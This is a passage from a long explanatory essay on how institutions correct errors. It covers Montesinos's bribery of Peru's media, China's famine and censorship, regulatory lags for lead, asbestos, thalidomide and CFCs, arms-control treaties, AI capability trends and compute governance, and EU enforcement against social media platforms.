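|---|---|---|
| Congress | Ten more votes for a majority; he bought 17 of the 69 opposition members | Under $300,000 |
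| Courts | Three of the five Supreme Court judges, and selected judges in lower courts | $250,000, partly a guess because some records are missing |
| Television | Every widely watched channel | More than $3 million |

The largest channel received $1.5 million a month. Another signed a contract that gave Montesinos control of its news for $500,000 a month. He could review each day's bulletins before they aired, and the channel could not broadcast anything about politics without his written approval.

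McMillan and Zoido think television owners received larger bribes than judges because of their bargaining power more than their wealth. The owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would not have tempted them, but many of their companies were deep in debt. If one member of Congress asked for too much, Montesinos could bribe another. He could not replace a television channel this way, because a single popular channel could expose him even if he had bribed all the others. Each owner could therefore demand a large share of what silence was worth to Montesinos.

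McMillan and Zoido also argue that the other checks depended on television. In their account, controlling television was useful to Montesinos by itself and more useful if he also controlled the courts, but controlling the courts was worth nothing if television stations could tell the public what he was doing. If an honest judge discovered a bribe, no major channel would report it, and the tabloids that Montesinos paid could slander the judge.

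The prices do not show that television is always the strongest check. Judges were cheap to bribe partly because the government had already weakened them. By 1997, it could dismiss the 73 per cent of the judiciary who held provisional posts. The size of a bribe also depends on how hard the recipient is to replace, so bribing a court with only one powerful judge might have cost far more.

Montesinos could use coercion if money failed. Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. In 1997 his channel reported on torture by the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The government took away Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own a television channel, and a compliant judge gave control to other shareholders. These actions led to protests in Lima and condemnation abroad, so repeating them would have risked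 more of both.

### How one tape brought down the government

Montesinos left one channel alone, a cable station called Channel N that had only tens of thousands of subscribers. Its owner, the newspaper *El Comercio*, was financially sound and valued its reputation. Montesinos thought small audiences could not hurt him. "What do I care about El Comercio?" he said on one tape, pointing out that it printed only 80,000 copies.

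In 2000 Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a tape from his office that showed him paying Alberto Kouri, an opposition congressman, $15,000 to join Fujimori's side. Two other opposition congressmen obtained the tape and showed it at a press conference on 14 September. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down, but Channel N broadcast the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The other channels soon showed it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax that November.

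Newspapers had accused the government of corruption for years without bringing it down. McMillan and Zoido attribute the film's greater effect partly to how people decide whether to protest. Suppose 100,000 people would each join a demonstration if they expected most of the others to come. If each reads about a bribe in a newspaper, none of them knows how many others have read about it, and they may all stay home. When the same film is on every screen, each person knows that the others have seen it. The film was also harder to deny than a written accusation.

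But publicity alone was not enough. Peru's economy had slowed, and Fujimori's re-election in May had been so obviously rigged that people were already protesting. That same year in Ukraine, an opposition politician released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma in which the speakers discussed how to get rid of Georgy Gongadze, a journalist who was later found beheaded. Thousands of people protested, but Kuchma controlled the newspapers and television, and he stayed in office until his term ended. In late 2004, after another rigged election, mass protests finally kept his chosen successor from taking power.

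In Fujimori's first year, retired Peruvian generals told American intelligence officers that Peru's intelligence service was in effect running the state. Measured from that warning, correction took about ten years.

### The famine that China's leaders could not see

Montesinos tapped the telephones of friends and enemies and watched hidden-camera feeds on 25 screens in his office, so he was unlikely to believe his own propaganda. A ruler who relies on frightened subordinates for information is more likely to make mistakes. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, which merged China's farms into huge communes and moved millions of farm workers into projects such as making steel. Local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes of grain that year, when the true figure was about 200 million. It took grain from the villages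 as if the reports were true, and kept exporting it while people starved.

Some leaders knew something was wrong. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter to Mao in July 1959. Mao dismissed him and started a campaign against people with similar views. After that, officials risked being branded enemies of the party if they reported hunger, and could expect praise for collecting too much grain.

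The economist Amartya Sen used the famine to argue that a free press protects people from starvation. According to Sen, no major famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. Rulers seldom go hungry themselves, but newspapers and elections can threaten their hold on power if they let others starve. Reporters also tell the government where food is running out. In China, censorship misled the leaders as well as the public. Sen wrote that at the height of the famine, the leaders thought they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

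Sen's argument is strongest for sudden disasters, which make dramatic news. It also fits evidence from India that state governments gave more relief where more people read newspapers. A free press is less effective against ordinary, lasting hunger. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze estimated that, because India's death rate in normal years was higher than China's, India had as many extra deaths about every eight years as China's famine caused in total.

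False reports explain only part of the famine. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, put rural deaths at between 16.5 and 45 million. They found that villages kept enough food on average to prevent a severe famine, but that it was very unevenly divided. Unusually, more people died in regions that produced more food per head. Meng and colleagues blame a system that took a larger share of food from productive regions and could not adjust how much it took when a harvest failed.

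An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose each person needs 180 kilograms of grain a year to survive, but planners want to leave everyone with 250. They expect a fertile region to grow 400 kilograms per person, so they plan to take 150, and a poorer region to grow 270, so they plan to take 20. Then both harvests fall by a fifth, but the planners still take the planned amounts. The fertile region grows 320 kilograms and keeps 170, which is too little to live on. The poorer region grows 216 and keeps 196. The two regions keep 183 on average, enough for everyone to survive if they shared it.

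In this example, the planners cause the damage by fixing their demands in advance and failing to change them, even if nobody lies about the harvest. Accurate reports would have helped only if they had reached the planners quickly and the planners had been willing to act on them. Mao's treatment of Peng made both less likely. A planning system can therefore fail because its information is false or because it cannot respond to true information. A free press helps with the second problem only if it can put pressure on the planners.

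### Censorship without total control

Later Chinese governments allowed much more criticism than Mao had. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of social media posts from nearly 1,400 services before the censors could delete them, then checked which ones disappeared. They concluded that the censors tolerated criticism of the state but tried to stop posts that might help people organise.

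The study compared sudden bursts of posts on different subjects. Lantern, a database of censorship research, summarises the main figures. During a burst about an event that might lead to collective action, the share of deleted posts was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. For bursts about government policy it was 1 point lower, and for other news 4 points lower. When collective action seemed possible, censors removed about 80 per cent of the posts, whether they criticised the state or supported it. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* gives the example of the artist Ai Weiwei's arrest in April 2011, which set off a burst of posts and a sharp rise in deletions.

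This fits what happened in Peru. A government can survive even when many people privately know its faults, as long as they cannot tell whether others will join them in protest. Leaving criticism online may even help the central government learn about dishonest local officials, which Mao's government struggled to do.

Researchers disagree about whether the censors mainly aim to prevent collective action. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts the findings of King and colleagues with those of Tai (2014), who argued that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The two explanations overlap, because news that damages the party can also lead people to protest. These findings describe Chinese censorship in the early 2010s, and the authorities may have changed what they delete since then.

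A government that tolerates some criticism can still suppress warnings. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, told colleagues in an online chat group about patients with a disease that looked like SARS. Police made him sign a statement saying he had spread false information. The government publicly confirmed on 20 January that the new coronavirus was spreading between people. Li died of it in February, and the police withdrew the reprimand in March.

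A free channel may also have little effect if few people use it. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months (1,800 students took part, according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*). Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive news. Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some students to read it, and these students kept reading after the encouragement ended.

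Uncensored news changed what students in China knew and thought. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that newly exposed students were 42.4 per cent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64 per cent more likely to consider studying abroad. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy and government.

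But the students passed on little of what they learned. Suppose every ten informed students together informed one more, and the newly informed did the same. News read by 100 students would then eventually reach only about 11 others. If every ten informed eight, it would reach 400 others. Chen and Yang calculate that censorship could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access, because few would look for sensitive news and those who found it would tell too few others.

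The students were not typical of China's population, and the experiment measured intentions more than political action. It still weakens the hope that access to uncensored news is enough. Beliefs changed a good deal once students started reading it, so low interest may partly result from censorship. People have little reason to look for news whose value they have never seen. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association. Peru's activists did something similar when they put screens in the streets.

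### Defeat, retreat and prosecution

Neither Germany nor Rwanda corrected itself. The Nazis controlled German radio until the Allies defeated them in 1945. RTLM stopped broadcasting in July 1994, when the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army led by Tutsis, took power. An international tribunal convicted two of the station's founders in 2003, but the court could act only because the rebels had won.

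China's leaders did end the famine themselves. By 1961 they were importing grain, taking less from the villages and closing the communal kitchens. Early the next year Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, told about 7,000 officials that human error had caused more of the disaster than nature had, and Mao accepted some of the blame. But the correction came after millions of deaths and left intact the system that had punished Peng for his warning, and the party still controls the press. Mao turned on Liu during the Cultural Revolution, and Liu died in custody in 1969.

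Peru comes closest to the optimists' account, because insiders, opposition politicians and an independent channel exposed the government, and public pressure then forced it out. Prosecutors charged about 1,600 people connected with Montesinos. Chile extradited Fujimori in 2007, and in 2009 a Peruvian court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for his part in murders and kidnappings. But the correction depended heavily on Montesinos's own choices to film his crimes and leave Channel N on the air.

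## Dangerous technologies: whether correction comes in time

Peru took about ten years to get rid of Montesinos, and its courts could still try him and Fujimori. But a poison or a weapon can do damage in ten years that no trial can repair. Historians have dated the first warnings about several dangerous products and the rules that followed, and the gaps range from two years to a century.

### Four correction lags

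The EU's European Environment Agency collected many such cases in the two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013). The *Conclusions* to the first volume describe many cases in which people ignored early warnings, and even "loud and late" ones. The table draws on these volumes and on the laws themselves. It dates each rule by its adoption and leaves out local bans that soon lapsed.

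| | First credible warning | First binding rule | Effective end | Years from warning to rule | Years from warning to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1922 | 1973 | 1996 | 51 | 74 |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1931 | 1999 | 33 | 101 |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | October 1959 | August 1961 | November 1961 | About 2 | About 2 |
| Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), worldwide | 1974 | 1987 | 2010 | 13 | 36 |

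Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain's 1931 asbestos rules covered only the dustiest factory jobs, so builders and shipyard workers had little protection. Asbestos cancers usually take decades to appear, and thousands of people in Britain still die each year from fibres they breathed before the ban.

The response to thalidomide looks like a success by comparison. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957. In October 1959 a neurologist asked the company whether it could damage nerves, and in August 1961 several West German states made it prescription-only. That November the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to babies with missing or shortened limbs. The company withdrew it within two weeks, after a newspaper reported his suspicion. But about 10,000 children worldwide suffered such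 injuries, because West Germany had no national register of birth defects. Doctors who saw one or two cases each did not know about the others, just as the British subpostmasters did not know about one another.

American children mostly escaped thalidomide because the law required a company to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, received the application in September 1960 and kept asking for better data, although the company complained to her superiors. She still had not approved the drug when news of the injuries came from Germany. The company had already given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, and the drug injured about 17 American children. Requiring evidence before sale protected far more people than West Germany's quick withdrawal did.

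These cases cannot show how often warnings are right, because the European Environment Agency looked for warnings that people should have heeded. Its second volume partly addresses this problem. In it, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that only four clearly were. Many of the others were still unresolved, so the true number could be higher. The agency also found that in most of its case studies, action was delayed because people were wrongly certain there was no harm.

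### Why lead took so long

In 1922 Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service that lead from petrol would settle as dust along busy streets. The Surgeon General asked the carmaker General Motors (GM) about the danger. As Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, GM's chief chemist replied that the company had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data. He was confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

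GM then paid the Bureau of Mines, a government agency, to test the additive on animals. The contract let the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, comment on draft reports and approve them before publication. Bureau staff had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" in their internal letters. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, refused to join the study because GM was funding it, and soon lost his contract with the bureau.

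In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, some after violent hallucinations. New York banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines published a report that found no risk to the public. Other scientists objected that its study had tested too few animals for too short a time. The Surgeon General called a conference in 1925, and the Oxford Lead Symposium records that a temporary halt in sales followed. A government committee then studied a small group of drivers and garage workers for a few months, found no good reason for a ban, and recommended more research. Sales resumed in 1926.

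For the next four decades the industry and scientists it paid did almost all of that research. Detection and reporting had worked by 1925, but the body that had to decide depended on evidence from the companies it was judging. The harm was also hard to see, because a child who lost a few points of intelligence looked like any other child, unlike a worker in a straitjacket, who made the front page. Henderson had predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed.

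Independent scientists showed in the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead than their preindustrial ancestors. By then carmakers needed unleaded petrol, because the Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhausts, the industry chose to meet the standard with catalytic converters, and lead ruins converters. These carmakers included GM, which had brought leaded petrol to market. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered cuts to lead in petrol in 1973, and the Ethyl Corporation sued and lost. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. The science was necessary, but the remedy came only after the lead industry had lost its most powerful ally, as the rival-power account would predict.

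### Why ozone went faster

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine breaks up ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Each chlorine atom survives the reaction, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured damage to the ozone layer.

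Other countries were slower, and international rules came only in the 1980s, although scientists had raised the issue in the early 1970s (Mégie 2006). In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third in about ten years. A NASA satellite had recorded the same loss, but software had flagged the readings as possible errors and scientists were still checking them. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

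A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont had opposed regulation for years, but in 1986 it supported an international limit. It expected to sell substitutes, and it did not want foreign rivals to escape rules that bound American firms. Alcohol was an alternative to lead, but GM and its partners expected to earn less from it. A substitute therefore speeds correction mainly when the companies that must change can profit from it.

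Ozone negotiators were also limiting chemicals that any government could monitor, because CFCs released in one country can be measured in the air of another. Such measurements later exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon after they published.

The protocol let governments tighten the schedule for listed chemicals by a vote, without waiting for every country to ratify a new treaty. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and two years later moved the date for rich countries to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch.

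Luck played a part even here. Farman wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that an end to the problem was in sight more through good fortune than good judgement. The chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that industry could have used bromine in place of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, so the world might have had a severe ozone hole in the 1970s, before scientists knew how to explain it. Scientists do not expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 state until about 2066.

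### The pause at Asilomar

Lead and asbestos harmed people one at a time, so survivors could at least learn from what happened to the victims. Bostrom warned that a new pathogen or a nuclear war might leave no chance to try again.

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread genes that cause cancer. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows they all did. About 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to continue. They matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory precautions to sealed facilities, and recommended using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The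 US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them.

The pause worked for reasons that will not always hold. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, the research organisation RAND's comparison of four technologies, Vermeer (2024) stresses that the community was small and the question narrow, since the scientists asked whether the experiments were safe and largely left ethics aside. Few companies had money at stake yet, and the pause lasted only months.

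The editing of human embryos turned out differently. Scientists began calling for restraint in 2015, but in 2018 a researcher in China announced the birth of babies whose genomes he had edited. Several other researchers had known of his plans but did not stop him. By then the field was larger, the commercial rewards were greater, and people disagreed about the ethics as well as the risks.

Asilomar is also weaker evidence than it seems that scientists averted a disaster. The feared bacteria never appeared, and regulators relaxed the guidelines within a few years as most of the work proved safe. The scientists may have prevented an accident, or an accident may never have been likely. The pause did little harm either way, which is a good argument for short pauses but a weaker one for long pauses.

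### A treaty without inspectors

A Soviet delegation joined the consensus at Asilomar. A month later, in March 1975, the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, banning countries from developing or producing biological weapons. The Soviet government, one of theTreaty's three official sponsors, was already building a secret organisation, Biopreparat, to make them. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and some of them used the new genetic methods to make bacteria resist antibiotics.

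The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The biologist Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it existed in 1992 and ordered it to stop, 13 years after the leak. Matthew Meselson and colleagues did not publish a map showing that the victims had lived or worked along a narrow strip downwind of the plant until 1994.

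The remedy came from a defector, foreign pressure and the collapse of the Soviet state, while the convention's procedures did little. Russia never fully opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets. The convention still gave outsiders a clear standard for condemning the programme, and most countries seem to have obeyed it, but one determined violator could have been enough to start an epidemic.

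### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

One attempt to control nuclear weapons failed, and another partly succeeded. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines onward. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working, and no country could veto punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

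*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. According to one of them, Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan as a way to lock in American dominance. On this account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, so neither had to trust the other's goodwill.

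The treaty let five countries keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. The other members renounced nuclear weapons, accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. President Kennedy had feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Only ten ever built it, according to Vermeer, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal.

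The inspectors also learned from a serious failure. Before the Gulf War of 1991, they regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq worked on a bomb at undeclared ones. In 1997 the IAEA's member states approved an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites, but each country may decline it. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

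### What treaties, deterrence and luck each explain

Treaties and inspections probably explain part of why so few countries have nuclear weapons, but American power also helped. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for protection, to abandon their weapons programmes. It is hard to say how much inspections would have achieved without such pressure.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot explain why countries with nuclear weapons have not used them in war since 1945. Deterrence, the fear of retaliation, is a better explanation, but it is a balance between rivals, not a procedure for correcting errors. It does little about false alarms and can make them more dangerous, because a government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to launch them quickly.

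On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The American crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some Soviet crew members' accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook.

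These officers acted as checks, and Soviet engineers later rewrote the warning software. But Petrov was guessing, and a more obedient officer might have passed the warning up the chain of command at a time of great tension. Organisations deserve some credit for employing people who hesitate, but it was luck that Arkhipov was aboard that submarine.

The treaties have also proved reversible. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, the last treaty limiting both countries' long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Arms control had some lasting effect, since the two countries still hold far fewer warheads than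 in the 1980s, but a check that took decades to build can lapse on a fixed date.

### What makes a technology controllable

Vermeer's comparison helps explain why governments controlled some technologies and not others. The ratings for genetic engineering apply to the period of the Asilomar meeting.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
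| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expensive or difficult to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

In this account, control depends mostly on whether a technology has physical parts. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but nobody can recall an algorithm once it has spread. American limits on encryption gained academic support after the National Security Agency started discussing its concerns openly in 1979, but that support faded as companies came to need strong encryption. The limits also led engineers to build deliberately weak encryption for export, and researchers were still finding security holes from this practice in 2023.

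Agreement on the danger matters too. Everyone who saw pictures of Hiroshima understood what a nuclear war would mean, and the biologists at Asilomar broadly agreed on which experiments worried them. Vermeer expects a pause in AI research to fail without similar agreement, and cites a proposed moratorium that even many of its signatories ignored.

Four technologies are too few to show which feature is decisive, and Vermeer chose them because people already propose them as models for AI. The rating for genetic engineering is also questionable. Vermeer lists no military use for it because he treats biological weapons as a separate subject, but Soviet scientists put it to military use almost at once.

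AI fits none of the columns neatly. Training the most capable systems takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical, but the finished model is a file that anyone can copy. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should use the chips as a "pause button". They propose a registry that tracks chips from factory to data centre, licences for large buyers, and hardware limits that block very large training runs. They concede that better algorithms will let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so officials would have to keep lowering the limit on training runs.

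The nuclear comparison is misleading here in several ways. Hatz's review points out that chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect than uranium, and that nuclear technology has no equivalent of a trained model that anyone can download. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear work from the start. AI is also useful in almost every industry, so banning it would mean giving up far more than a weapon. Many of the works Hatz covers therefore reject simply copying the IAEA.

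Hatz still defends the comparison, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, despite its tight security. One of the reviewed works concludes from this that an AI developer should not postpone safety research until just before it builds a powerful system, since its rivals would probably be close behind.

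### The arithmetic of delay

AI poses a further difficulty for lawmakers because it changes while they debate it. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a system's "time horizon" is the task length at which it is likely to succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

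If a law takes T months and the horizon doubles every d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) while lawmakers work. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a law that takes two years allows about 6.7 doublings, or roughly a hundredfold increase. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on their harder tasks. A hundredfold increase would take that to 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work, so the evidence lawmakers started with would describe systems far less capable than those available when they finished.

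The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant for two years, and small changes in the doubling time greatly affect the result. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of about seven months for the period from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, growth over two years would be about elevenfold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent. Even a 10 per cent change in either direction to the 3.6-month figure would shift the two-year result to between about 67-fold and 170-fold.

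Nobody can extend the trend indefinitely. A 13-year lag like the one for CFCs would cover 43 doublings and multiply the horizon by about ten trillion, giving tasks longer than all of human history. METR's researchers think it is risky to speculate even about horizons of months or years. Their test tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length require people to work together.

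A hundredfold longer horizon also does not make a system a hundred times more useful or dangerous. METR (2026) warns that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work a system can automate, and that some work needs a success rate of 98 per cent or more, not 50. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems improved from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both steps are tenfold.

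AI does less well on messier work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked AI models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's trend with data on real work inside two AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A constant gap of that size would mean that AI can handle only much shorter tasks than projected, but not that it is improving more slowly. Naam says the gap is widening, though, which would mean that AI is improving more slowly at real work than the tests suggest.

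The calculation is therefore best read as a warning that evidence can go out of date. This matters most for rules that depend on what AI can do, such as a list of forbidden capabilities. A law that makes companies pay for the harm they cause can stay the same as the technology improves, although some errors cannot be undone even if the company pays for them.

Lawmakers can also shorten the delay. If they took one year instead of two, the horizon would grow about tenfold in the meantime instead of a hundredfold. They could also follow the example of the Montreal Protocol, whose members agreed on the basic rules once and then tightened the limits by vote. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a panel of experts to revise their computing thresholds in a similar way. Such a panel would need to meet often, because the protocol allows up to four years between scientific assessments, and at the current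 rate the horizon would double about 13 times in that period.

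## Social media and AI since 2016: how present institutions have done

Before AI, lawmakers had to regulate another fast-moving information technology, social media. Facebook grew from a student website in 2004 to two billion monthly users in 2017, but most of the laws that now govern it date from after 2020. The rules for AI are even newer, and few have yet been tested by a serious violation.

### Warnings from the Philippines and Myanmar

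Rodrigo Duterte won the Philippine presidency in May 2016, and his supporters used networks of fake Facebook accounts to attack his critics. The Philippine news site Rappler traced 26 such accounts and estimated that they could reach up to three million people. Maria Ressa, Rappler's co-founder, took the findings to Facebook that August and published them in October. She was soon getting as many as 90 hostile messages an hour. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), a conversation with Harari, she recalls that by 2017 women journalists in the Philippines faced ten times as many attacks as men.

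In March 2019, about two and a half years after Ressa's warning, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts linked to Duterte's former social media manager. It did so voluntarily, without an order from a court or regulator. In June 2020, a Manila judge convicted Ressa of cyber-libel.

In Myanmar, activists and researchers had warned Facebook since 2013 that people were using it to stir up hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Most people there reached the internet through Facebook, but in early 2015 the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. A year later UN investigators called for Myanmar's top generals to be prosecuted for genocide, and Facebook removed the commander-in-chief's account the same day. Facebook later agreed that it had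 not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Rohingya refugees sued the company for $150 billion in 2021, but an American judge dismissed the case.

In both countries, outsiders detected and reported the problem years before Facebook acted. The loop then stopped because nobody outside the company had the authority to make a decision it had to follow.

### How much harm the platforms did

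Myanmar's army carried out the killings, and it might have attacked the Rohingya even without Facebook. A medium can encourage violence without being its main cause, as with hate radio in Rwanda. It is also hard to say how many votes fake accounts won for Duterte, who was popular for other reasons.

The evidence on mental health is better but still contested. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin could compare students before and after it arrived. They found in 2022 that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. In a 2018 experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Those who left became slightly happier and less polarised, but knew less about the news.

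Other experiments found no effect. Around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. After three months, those users' political views were no less polarised. This is good evidence against a large, quick effect of ranking on individual opinions, but it cannot show how ten years of ranked feeds affected politics, because parties and newspapers also adapted to the feeds.

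A platform can have small average effects and still severely harm a few people, but small average effects make it hard to prove that the platform injured any particular person. European and American institutions have dealt with this problem differently.

### European fines

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids much of the argument about harm by punishing companies that fail to look for it. The largest platforms, those that at least a tenth of the EU's population visits each month, must assess the risks their services create, reduce them, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

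These duties have applied since August 2023, and the Commission had imposed three fines by early December 2026. It fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million in December 2025, almost exactly two years after opening the case. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, one of X's breaches was obstructing researchers who wanted its data, which made other harms harder to detect. The Commission then fined two Chinese online marketplaces, Temu (€200 million in May 2026) and AliExpress (€550 million in July).

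The fines have resolved little so far. X asked an EU court to annul its fine. In September the US Justice Department applied to support the company (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*), so a rival power is helping a company resist a regulatory check.

Companies have also promised changes that outsiders could not verify. AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025 and was still fined a year later. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission found the commitments lacked measurable targets and outside verification. A board of national regulators thought some of the measures in X's compliance plan were too weak, but the Commission accepted the plan after X clarified it. The board also found that outsiders consistently identified risks that the platforms' own assessments had missed.

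Sometimes a platform identifies a risk and does too little about it. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of letting scammers show users millions of fraudulent adverts. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), this risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. The case began in April 2024 and has no final decision. *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta rejects the findings.

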